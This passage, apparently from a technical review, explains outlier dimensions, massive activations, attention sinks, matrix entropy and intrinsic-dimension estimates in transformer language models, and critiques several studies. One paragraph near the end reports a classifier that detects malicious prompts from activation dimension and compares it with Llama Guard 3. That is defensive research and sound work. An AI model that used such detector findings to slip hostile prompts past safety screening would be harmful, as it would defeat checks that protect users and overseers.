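Trained models nevertheless have a privileged basis, meaning their activations line up with the coordinate axes. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) builds on Tim Dettmers' finding that certain coordinates, now called outlier dimensions, reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In the paper's own model, which had 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a batch of 128 texts.

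Any such threshold is arbitrary, so they also measured kurtosis. For a hidden state with entries xᵢ and mean entry μ, this is

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

Entries drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3, and so should the entries of a vector in a random direction. A vector with 1,279 entries of ±1 and a single entry of 20 has a kurtosis of about 73. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but randomly rotating them lowered it to almost exactly 3.

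### Why suspicion fell on the optimiser

Something in the model or its training must break the symmetry between axes. One candidate was layer normalisation, which has a separate learned scale for each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a single shared scale instead, and the outliers remained.

Another possible cause was rounding error, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. The researchers rotated the weights of a trained model and found that its test loss, about 3.02, hardly changed. They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers appeared in the layers' coordinates but not in the stream's. When each read from the stream and each write to it had its own rotation, the outliers nearly disappeared. Both models performed as well as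 the original, which suggests that transformers don't need a privileged basis and acquire one as a side effect of training.

That left Adam, the optimiser that (with variants) trains most language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. The resulting step depends on the choice of axes. If the gradient for two weights stays at (1, 0), Adam takes a step of about (1, 0), in units of the learning rate. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the same gradient into (0.71, 0.71), and Adam now takes a step of about (1, 1), which is 41% longer. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the axes doesn't change the step. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the most likely cause but did not test this.

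In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether the optimiser causes the outliers. They trained small GPT-2 models and found that the activations had a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which keeps only the average of squared gradients, and about 3 with SGD. The SGD model also predicted text worst, so its low kurtosis might have reflected poor training. To separate the two explanations, they built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam's averaging and rotates the resulting step back. It removed the outliers without making the models worse.

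Two other results also point to Adam as a cause of the outliers, and the evidence for this is now fairly strong. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories developed outliers with Adam but not with SGD. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that lacked the usual outliers, which Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens using an optimiser chosen to avoid privileged bases.

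Which coordinates become large seems to be a matter of chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M with different random seeds, and the three largest coordinates on the dominant token were different in each. In the standard version, the final top three were already in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. Coordinate numbers therefore don't carry over from one model to another, even if the two have the same architecture and training data.

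### Massive activations

Outlier dimensions can be large at every position in a text, but the most extreme values occur on very few tokens. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues named these values "massive activations" and defined them as entries whose absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median for the layer. They found these activations mainly on the first token and on delimiters such as full stops, in the same few coordinates for every text. Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, so McClendon and colleagues tracked the largest coordinate of the dominant token instead of using fixed thresholds.

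Massive activations appear abruptly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the first token's activation vector looked much like the others until layer 7, where its values jumped by a factor of several hundred. The vector's length and direction then hardly changed until near the end of the network, and they were nearly the same for texts from different tasks.

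One jump is enough because each sub-layer only adds to the residual sum. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, recorded what each sub-layer adds. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 blocks writes the massive activation. The sub-layers after it add values to those coordinates that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive activation remains in the sum until the MLP in block 31 cancels it by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 3 8B, the last MLP does the cancelling, so every intermediate state after the jump still contains the massive activation. Some models need more than one step, such as Qwen2.5 7B, which builds up its massive activations in two MLPs.

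### How an MLP produces such large values

The SwiGLU design described earlier multiplies two expansions of the same input. If both respond to the same direction, the output grows with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues found that, in Llama 2 7B, the output at an affected coordinate k is approximately

outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a trigger direction of length 1, and λₖ is a number that is unusually large for these coordinates. An input whose projection onto s is 10 produces 100 times as much output as one whose projection is 1. The affected coordinates share almost the same s, which explains why they all become large together and in fixed proportions.

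This derivation assumes that SwiGLU's smooth threshold function passes its input through almost unchanged. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked six models and found that only one approximately satisfied this assumption. They instead trace the effect to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In Llama-3.2-1B, this is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 for the first token of a random text, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value.

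To test whether this coordinate was responsible, they fed the MLP random vectors and moved the largest entry to a chosen position. Massive activations appeared when the entry was at position 894, but not at 0 or 1,742. When coordinate 894 is large, the output again grows with its square and is almost entirely a multiple of one neuron's output vector, which has a few very large entries. Both accounts therefore include quadratic growth, though they differ on the threshold function, and a single coordinate can be seen as an especially simple trigger direction.

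The first token meets the trigger condition because it can attend only to itself. All its attention weights are 1, so for this token the attention layer applies the same linear map in every text. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary entry of Llama 3 8B at the start of a text, and 99.77% of them developed massive activations. They rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Delimiters seem to reach the trigger direction in a similar way, by attending mostly to themselves in the early layers.

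### Attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention despite contributing little. Shi and colleagues report that sinks in Qwen3-4B begin in the layer right after the jump.

Very large activations affect attention through normalisation. For example, RMSNorm with scale factors of 1 turns the width-4 hidden states (1000, 1, −1, 2) and (1000, −2, 3, 0) both into (2.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0) to one decimal place, because the large entry almost entirely determines the divisor. The attention layer therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the token was, and computes almost the same key. A head can learn queries that match this key when no other token is more relevant.

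Heads need such a default because softmax makes their weights sum to 1. If a head gives three tokens a score of −3 each, indicating that none is relevant, softmax still assigns each a weight of 0.33. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator, which lowers each weight to 0.04 and lets the head attend to almost nothing. In their GPT-2 models, this reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%, but the outlier dimensions persisted. They conclude that sinks come from softmax and from the causal mask, which makes the first token the only one visible from every position.

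Sinks and massive activations can also occur separately. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with various changes to the standard design. The sink rate in the table is the share of heads that concentrate their attention on the first token.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each sub-layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
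| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gated by the current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third models have sinks without especially large activations, and the last has enormous activations with few sinks. All five predict text about equally well, so neither phenomenon seems essential. Heads in the gated model largely stop using sinks once they have an explicit switch, which supports the idea that heads use sinks to switch themselves off.

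Training settings also affect the size of massive activations. Without weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, the largest activation in the standard model rose from 3,818 to 12,275, even though the sink rate fell. McClendon and colleagues found that its peak during training is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve the peak. The size of a massive activation is therefore a poor measure of how much the model uses it.

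### Three ways to count directions

To measure how far a few directions dominate a matrix, researchers usually turn its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … into shares that add up to 1:

pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Matrix entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

It is 0 bits if one direction accounts for everything and log₂ r bits if r directions have equal shares. Raising 2 to the power H turns the entropy into an equivalent number of equally used directions. The participation ratio is another such count:

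PR = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

It gives small shares less weight than entropy does. Both are special cases of one formula that *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses to compare several measures of representation quality.

In 2007, Roy and Vetterli defined effective rank as 2 raised to the entropy of the shares qⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), which use the singular values without squaring them. Other researchers use the same name for 2ᴴ, which can have a very different value.

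Suppose a text has 101 tokens whose hidden states are all perpendicular. If they all have length 1, every measure gives 101. If the first token's hidden state instead has length 100, it accounts for 10,000 of the total squared length of 10,100, or 99%, and the entropy falls from 6.7 to 0.15 bits. The table also includes the earlier two-token matrix.

| Measure | Rows (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 101 equal tokens | 101 tokens, first one long |
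|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2 | 101 | 101 |
| Effective rank (Roy and Vetterli) | 1.75 | 101 | 20 |
| 2ᴴ | 1.38 | 101 | 1.11 |
| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 101 | 1.02 |

The last column contradicts a theorem in *Layer by Layer* that effective rank is at most the exponential of matrix entropy. Here the effective rank is 20 and the exponential is 1.11. The inequality should be reversed, because matrix entropy is computed from squared singular values, and squaring increases the share of the largest ones. The error doesn't affect the paper's measurements, but effective ranks and entropies from different studies are not interchangeable.

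All these measures count directions in a flat space. A curved cloud of points can spread along many directions and still have a low intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally.

### The drop in entropy in middle layers

Skean and colleagues computed the matrix entropy of individual texts at every layer of several models. In Pythia-410M, a decoder-only model, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. The drop deepened during training and was larger in bigger Pythia models, up to the 1-billion-parameter version. In BERT, which sees the whole text at once, entropy stayed high throughout. Mamba processes text in sequence without attention, and its entropy varied less across layers than Pythia's.

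They read the drop as an information bottleneck, in which the middle layers discard details and keep what matters for later predictions. They attributed it to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each element from the ones before it, because they saw a similar drop in an image model that predicts patches in order but not in other image models. The middle layers also gave better results than the last layer on many tasks, which fit the idea that the middle layers had filtered out noise. Even so, they left the cause of the compression to future research.

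One of their own measurements points towards massive activations instead. The outputs of attention and the MLP were only mildly compressed, but the entropy dropped markedly once these outputs were added to the residual stream. They took this as a sign that residual connections filter out noise. A massive activation would produce the same pattern, since after the initial jump it is in the residual stream and hardly present in what individual layers add.

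### One long row is enough

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a massive activation must lower the entropy if it is large enough. Let x₀ be the first token's hidden state and xᵢ the hidden states of the other tokens. Their theorem is

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

M is the squared length of x₀, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other rows. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other rows line up with x₀:

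α = (1/R) · Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀, and the sum runs over all tokens except the first. It is 0 if every other row is perpendicular to x₀ and 1 if every row lies along the same line.

As the first section explained, σ₁² is the rows' total squared projection onto the direction that makes this total largest. It is therefore at least the total along the direction of x₀. The first row, x₀, contributes its full squared length, M, to that total. Each other row contributes ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ, and these contributions add up to αR, so σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

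All the squared singular values add up to M + R. Writing c for M/R, the first direction's share is therefore at least

p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

In the example with one long token, M is 10,000, R is 100 and α is 0, so p₁ is at least 100/101, or 99%. Given this minimum, the entropy is highest when all the other directions have equal shares, as they do here, so the upper bound that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues derive equals the 0.15 bits calculated above.

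The other 100 tokens are just as different from one another as before. Removing the first row gives an entropy of 6.6 bits, close to the original 6.7. So matrix entropy can be low even when no information has been lost. In Llama, the row that dominates the matrix is usually the same whatever the text.

Measurements suggest that real models are close to this extreme. In Pythia-410M, the bound was loose in the early layers but almost matched the measured entropy in the middle layers, where αR was small compared with M. Across six models and 7,500 maths problems, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length correlated with changes in entropy at −0.9 on average. The correlation with changes in the sink rate was weaker, at 0.58.

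Skean and colleagues' comparison of models can't show which explanation is right, because autoregressive transformers have both a training objective that might favour compression and a causal mask that isolates the first token. A drop in entropy that remains after removing the first token's row would be better evidence for a bottleneck.

### Removing the massive activation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also intervened on Llama-3-8B by setting the first layer's MLP output to zero for the first token only. They left that token's attention output and all other tokens' updates in place. This prevented the massive activation from forming, and the first token's length stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' lengths.

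| Llama-3-8B | Normal model | Without the MLP's output on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Sink rate | 0.85 to 1.0 | 0 |

Here, the sink rate is the share of heads that give the first token an average attention weight of at least 0.3. Similar interventions worked in Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, which build up their massive activations in stages. Blocking one stage reduced the compression, and blocking all of them removed it.

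The size of the effect on entropy is harder to judge because the paper gives its values in bits in some places and calls them normalised in others. If the entropy after the intervention is 0.5 bits, that is equivalent to only 1.4 directions, so the matrix would still be highly concentrated. If 0.5 means half of the maximum, a 200-token text would have an entropy of 3.8 bits, equivalent to about 14 directions. Only the second reading fits the claim that the compression is gone.

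The intervention shows that sinks in Llama-3-8B depend on the massive activation, but sinks formed without massive activations in models that Sun and colleagues trained with different normalisation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues themselves mention models in which sinks persisted after the compression had disappeared. Gemma 7B has a different mechanism, in which the first token's vector is long from the start and the imbalance arises because the other tokens' vectors become shorter.

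They also propose that massive activations divide the network into phases of mixing, compression and refinement. The theorem supports only the part about the singular values. Whether middle layers also discard information about the text can't be determined from the length of the first token's activation vector.

### Cosine similarity, anisotropy and PCA

Researchers had earlier debated anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh measured the average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between the hidden states of randomly chosen words in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. If directions were spread evenly, the average would be near 0. In GPT-2's last layer it was about 0.99, which suggested that the layer's hidden states all lay in a narrow cone.

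A single outlier coordinate can make the cosine similarity between two vectors high. The vectors (50, 1, 2) and (50, 2, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but without the first coordinate they are perpendicular. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that one to three coordinates often dominate cosine similarity in language models, and that subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation largely corrects for this.

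Other studies, including that of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, define anisotropy as p₁, the share of the first singular direction. The two definitions can disagree completely. Compare two small matrices:

- In matrix A, the first token has length 100, another 100 tokens have length 1, and all are perpendicular.
- In matrix B, 100 tokens all have the value 10 in one shared coordinate, plus a value of 1 in a coordinate of their own.

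p₁ is 0.99 in both A and B, but the cosine similarity between any two tokens is 0 in A and 0.99 in B. One long row causes the high p₁ in A, and one large column causes it in B.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average row and then finds the directions with the most variance, has the same problem with matrix A. The first component still accounts for 99% of the variance, and a plot of the first two components would show one distant point and a tight cluster of all the others. In matrix B, subtracting the average removes the shared coordinate because it has the same value for every token.

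### Which controls help

The entropies of the two matrices after various corrections, in bits, follow directly from the definitions.

| Correction | A: one long token | B: one shared large coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Drop the first token | 6.64 | 0.14 |
| Scale every token to length 1 | 6.66 | 0.14 |
| Subtract the average row | 0.15 | 6.63 |
| Remove the top singular direction | 6.64 | 6.63 |

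Dropping the first token is the simplest correction for a massive activation, and it leaves the other rows unchanged. It fails if a full stop later in the text also has a massive activation, so looking for unusually long rows is safer than relying on position. Scaling every row to the same length handles any number of long rows but discards real differences in length. Neither correction addresses outlier dimensions, and scaling does not change cosine similarities.

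Removing the top direction works for both matrices, but it also removes whatever else lies along that direction. In the earlier example of two texts, the direction with the most variance in the dataset matrix tracked the topic, so removing it would have lost the information of interest. Real layers can also have several dominant directions, and the result then depends on how many the researcher removes.

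Dataset matrices made from last tokens leave out the first token's long hidden state, but they still contain the outlier dimensions. Averages over all tokens include it. If the first token's hidden state has length 1,000 and the text has 100 tokens, it adds a vector of length 10 to the average, which could be as long as a typical token's hidden state. This makes the average depend much more strongly on text length, an effect described earlier.

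Filtering tokens for another purpose may not solve the problem either. To choose informative layers for a method that speeds up text generation, *Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) kept the 30% of tokens at which the model was least certain of the next token, then averaged their states in blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the matrix entropy still fell sharply after the first layer and then rose to a peak around layer 27. But this filter would tend to keep the first token, because almost any word can follow the start of a text, so the drop is weak evidence that the other tokens become compressed.

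### Rank collapse

A matrix can also lose directions because its rows actually become similar. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that this happens when attention layers are stacked without residual connections or MLPs. Each layer replaces a token's state with a weighted average of states, and repeated averaging removes the differences between tokens. In the limit, all rows are identical and the matrix has rank 1, so researchers call this rank collapse.

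In a simplified example without value and output matrices, two tokens start with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first attends only to itself, while the second gives a weight of 0.7 to the first and 0.3 to itself. If each layer replaces each row with its weighted average, the second row becomes (0.7, 0.3) after one layer, (0.91, 0.09) after two and (0.973, 0.027) after three. The angle between the rows shrinks from 90 degrees to less than 2. If each layer instead adds the weighted average to the existing row, the angle after three layers is still 21 degrees, because each token keeps some of its own earlier content.

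Rank collapse and massive activations both bring matrix entropy close to zero, but removing the first token distinguishes them. The entropy then rises if a massive activation had lowered it, but stays low after rank collapse because the remaining rows are still nearly identical. Attention sinks may help to prevent rank collapse. According to McClendon and colleagues, Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that a head attending to the first token adds little information from other positions, which limits how much the tokens mix.

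## How many dimensions do a layer's activations occupy?

The "dimension" of a layer's activations can mean at least three numbers. One is the width, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The linear dimension is the number of directions that account for nearly all the variance, and effective rank and matrix entropy are smoother versions of this count. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the set of activations locally.

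The linear and intrinsic dimensions can differ greatly. For example, a path could start one unit along the first coordinate axis, run straight to the point one unit along the second, then to the third, and so on through all 4,096 axes. The path varies along thousands of directions, so its linear dimension is in the thousands, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance travelled is enough to locate any point on it.

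Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured the linear and intrinsic dimensions of last-token activations from 10,000 sentences in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The linear dimension, which they defined as the number of principal components that account for 99% of the variance, grew in proportion to model width and reached the order of 1,000. The intrinsic dimension stayed on the order of 10 at every width.

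The two measures also responded to different properties of the text. Lee and colleagues generated sentences from a template with 12 slots and 50 possible words for each slot. Choosing every word independently gives 12 degrees of freedom, and choosing neighbouring words in fixed pairs gives 6. By the end of training, the intrinsic dimension reflected how many meaningful combinations a set of sentences allowed. The linear dimension reflected the variety of word combinations, even after shuffling had destroyed their meaning.

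### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

PCA can measure the linear dimension, but intrinsic dimension requires a method that works on small neighbourhoods. The most common one is TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second-nearest, r₂.

Suppose the points around a given point spread evenly over D dimensions. The number of them within a distance r is then proportional to rᴰ, just as the area of a disc grows with the square of its radius. Once r₂ is known, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/x of the centre, for any x above 1, is therefore x⁻ᴰ. But r₁ is less than r₂/x exactly when r₂/r₁ is greater than x, so

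P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x⁻ᴰ

It follows that ln(r₂/r₁) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/D. Averaging it over all points and inverting the result gives the estimate:

D ≈ 1 / average of ln(r₂/r₁)

The average log ratio is 1 for points on a line and 0.5 for points on a plane. An average of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20, and the second neighbour is then typically only about 5% farther away than the first. In high dimensions all the near neighbours are almost equally far away, so the estimate depends on small differences between their distances.

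If the log ratios were independent, 10,000 points would give a standard error of about 1%. This covers only sampling error, so the estimate can still be wrong if the points are not spread evenly over the neighbourhood.

An older method, the maximum-likelihood estimator that Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004, uses k neighbours of each point:

D ≈ 1 / average of ln(rₖ/rᵢ), for i from 1 to k − 1

For example, suppose a point's five nearest neighbours are at distances 0.90, 0.93, 0.96, 0.98 and 1.00. The log ratios of the last distance to the others are 0.105, 0.073, 0.041 and 0.020. Their average is 0.060, and the inverse of that average gives a local dimension of about 17. Researchers then combine the local dimensions across points, usually by averaging their inverses. With two neighbours per point (k = 2), this method is TwoNN.

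The choice of neighbours matters because dimension depends on scale. A crumpled sheet of paper looks three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness, two-dimensional at somewhat larger distances, and three-dimensional again at the size of the whole ball. In activations, noise can raise the estimate at short distances, and curvature can distort it at long ones.

GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, makes the scale adjustable. It usually compares the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the 2k-th. If μ is the ratio of the second distance to the first, its probability density is

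f(μ) = D (μᴰ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / (B(k, k) · μ^(D(2k − 1) + 1))

where B(k, k) is a constant that depends only on k. GRIDE finds the D that makes the observed ratios most likely. Setting k = 1 gives TwoNN again. For larger k, a rough version is easier to follow: doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the radius by 2^(1/D), so D is about ln 2 / ln(r₂ₖ/rₖ). In 20 dimensions, the 64th neighbour is only about 3.5% farther away than the 32nd.

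Researchers repeat the calculation for several values of k and look for a range where the estimate is nearly constant. Some papers label the scale by the smaller neighbour number and others by the larger, so the same scale can be called 32 in one paper and 64 in another.

### A peak in the middle layers

Early results on transformers came mostly from protein and image models. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, averaged the hidden states in each sequence and applied TwoNN to the averages. In three protein models, the dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, then fell to between 5 and 7. Evolutionary relationships between proteins were easiest to recover from the layers where the dimension stayed low. In image models, the dimension also peaked early, and the representations matched image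 categories best in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. The results for language models were only preliminary and included a more irregular curve for Llama 2 70B.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of language models. It covers OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, all with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The researchers drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens, which could end mid-sentence, from each of three collections (novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a mixture of sources). They split these into partitions of 10,000 and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer.

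They applied GRIDE and chose one scale by eye for each model and collection, usually with k around 32. Halving or doubling the scale hardly changed the curves. All the estimates were on the order of 10, hundreds of times smaller than the width.

In all five models, the dimension rose to a peak and then fell. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it lasted from about layer 17 to 23. Each model also had a second peak near the end, which was usually smaller but in OLMo was as high as the first. Cheng and colleagues retested two of the models with sequences of 128 tokens and got similar results.

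The peak depends on training and word order. It was missing in untrained models and grew as Pythia trained. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into sequences, the dimension stayed low throughout the network. The paper describes the peak with shuffled tokens as "significantly reduced" in one place and absent in another, so the safer conclusion is that shuffling removes most of it.

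This comparison is slightly flawed because the scale was not always the same for intact and shuffled text. For Llama on the novels, for example, k was 32 for intact text and 128 for shuffled text. The estimates were stable when k was halved or doubled, so this mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but that test doesn't cover a fourfold change.

### What changes at the peak

To find out whether the peak marks a change in what the activations represent, Cheng and colleagues compared the neighbours of each text at different layers. They used information imbalance, which measures how well closeness in one space predicts closeness in another. For each text, they found its nearest neighbour in space A and looked up that neighbour's rank by distance in space B. Then

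Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B

where N is the number of texts. If A's nearest neighbours are also nearest in B, Δ is close to 0. If they are no closer in B than random texts, their average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. With 10,000 texts, an average rank of 500 gives 0.1.

The information imbalance from space A to space B can differ from the imbalance from B to A. Suppose A holds each town's position on a map and B holds only its longitude. Towns that are close on the map have similar longitudes, so A predicts B well. But two towns with the same longitude can be on different continents, so B predicts A badly.

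Around the peak, the imbalance from the current layer to the first layer was high, meaning that texts close together at the peak had not been close in the input. Each peak layer also predicted fewer of the layers after it, as expected if the representation changed quickly there. The pattern was less clear in OLMo.

Peak layers in different models predicted one another well. Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted the other models better than those models predicted them. Some layers outside the peaks also matched across models, so a match does not require a high dimension.

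The researchers also trained small classifiers on each layer's activations. Accuracy at predicting a sentence's length fell at or shortly before the start of the peak. Accuracy at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained also fell, then recovered somewhat in later layers. Meanwhile, other classifiers got better at detecting sentences with two adjacent words swapped, two clauses in the wrong order, or a noun or verb replaced by a random one. These classifiers generally came close to their best accuracy during the peak, as did classifiers for sentiment and toxicity.

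Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models first complete an abstract analysis of the text during the peak. The results fit this idea, but they do not show that the analysis requires a high dimension, because accuracy on the abstract tasks stayed high in later layers, after the dimension had fallen. Valeriani and colleagues had associated abstract information with the fall in dimension. The two studies used different data, pooling methods and tests of content, any of which could explain the disagreement.

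Models tended to predict the next token better when the peak started earlier. The layer where the peak started had a rank correlation of 0.65 with average surprisal (the negative log probability of the actual next token). A higher peak also went with better prediction, but that correlation was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). Each correlation used only 15 points, from five models on three collections, and points from the same model are not independent, so these results are weak evidence about whether an early peak makes a model better.

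### Sentence structure and the final word

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) later found the same peak with TwoNN in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, three of which were not in the original study. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) also found dimensions of only 1 to 3% of the width in six smaller models, but describes the profile across layers as an hourglass.

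Baroni and colleagues then used pairs of sentences that differ in one aspect of their structure. In the first set, they joined four clauses with either "and" or "that". Using "that" nests each clause inside the previous one, and these sentences had a higher dimension from around the peak onwards. In the second set, they compared sentences such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" with easier versions that put the relative clause at the end. The harder version had a higher dimension only up to the peak, and afterwards the easier version had the higher dimension in four of the six models. Sentences with an ambiguous relative clause had slightly higher dimensions than unambiguous ones at most layers.

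The reversal shows how much the result depends on where the researchers record activations. In the easier sentences of the second set, the last token is inside the relative clause, and that position alone could raise the dimension in later layers. The more complex version also had higher surprisal in all three sets and all six models, so the dimension may partly reflect the model's uncertainty.

In four of the six models, removing a layer in the peak was especially likely to change the predicted next token for the sentences with four clauses. The other sets of sentences showed no such pattern. This is some causal evidence that these layers matter for nested sentences, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their dimension from everything else they do.

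The final word of a passage causes a more general difficulty. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, collected 10,000 passages ending in nouns and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. Passages with the same last word tend to have similar activations, so they form clusters. A small neighbourhood stays inside one cluster and measures how context changes a single word's activation, while a large one reaches other clusters and measures how different words are arranged.

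The switch occurs when the number of passages per word equals k, the larger of GRIDE's two neighbour numbers. With N passages, this happens at N/k different words, or about 78 for 10,000 passages and k = 128. Osman and colleagues confirmed the prediction in eight models. Adding nouns lowered the estimate up to the switch, then raised it until it levelled off.

This can reverse a comparison. In Qwen3-8B, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions when the samples contained more than 2,600 nouns and about 43 prepositions. On average, each noun appeared in fewer than four passages and each preposition in over 200. At k = 128, the estimate for nouns was therefore based on comparisons between different words, while the estimate for prepositions was based mostly on comparisons between uses of the same word. With 25 words of each type and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

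The random sequences in the study by Cheng and colleagues probably mix both cases. Out of 10,000 English sequences, several hundred will end in "the", while many other final words will appear only once or twice. This mix makes the height of the peak hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain the effect of shuffling, because shuffled text has the same word frequencies.

Osman and colleagues still found the peak in this test, at all six scales they tried, both within single words and across many. A second, sharper peak in the last layers, which they consider an artefact, appeared only near the switch, where previously separate clusters began to overlap.

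### The tokens within one prompt

All these results come from dataset matrices. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the dimension of a single text's activation matrix. It applies GRIDE to the second and fourth neighbours of every token in 2,244 texts from the Pile, each cut to 1,024 tokens. The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B.

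Unlike matrix entropy, such an estimate hardly changes when the first token has a massive activation. That token is almost equally far from all the others, so its log ratio is close to zero, but it is only one of 1,024 tokens in the average. Large coordinates that vary from token to token can still dominate the distances.

The dimension again peaked in the early to middle layers, but shuffling the tokens raised the peak. Cutting the text into smaller pieces before shuffling them raised it further. Replacing random words had a similar effect, which was already measurable with 10% of the words replaced and typically levelled off once 40 to 60% were replaced.

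| | Last tokens of many texts | All tokens of one text |
|---|---|---|
| Typical estimate | around 40 | around 10 |
| Peak | early to middle layers in most models | early to middle layers |
| Effect of shuffling | lower | higher |
| Relation to surprisal | higher peak, slightly lower surprisal (across models and collections) | higher dimension, higher surprisal (across texts) |

Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the tokens of an intact text have a low dimension because their meanings are related. They also suggest that shuffling lowers the dimension of last tokens because shuffled texts have less meaning in common. A lack of shared meaning therefore raises the dimension in the first explanation but lowers it in the second. The dimension of last tokens may instead fall because a model can combine little of a shuffled context into the final state, which leaves fewer ways for texts with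 the same last word to differ.

The link with surprisal within texts was positive at almost every layer in all four models. To explain it, Viswanathan and colleagues considered a simple case in which every probability distribution over n possible next tokens is equally likely. The average entropy of these distributions is then

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n − 0.42

so it grows with the number of options. Real logits do not spread out in this way, and the argument does not prove that a higher dimension causes more uncertainty. In Llama, the correlation between the log of the logits' dimension and the average entropy of the predictions was 0.6.

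They also tried to detect malicious prompts from the dimension at each layer. A linear classifier was 90 to 94% accurate on three sets of prompts with 500 to 1,000 tokens, compared with 53 to 80% for the safety model Llama Guard 3. But on one set, its accuracy was only 59 to 68% for prompts of 100 to 500 tokens. In another set, the harmless examples came from the Pile and the attacks from elsewhere, so the classifier could have learned to distinguish the sources.

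### Can the true dimension rise at all?

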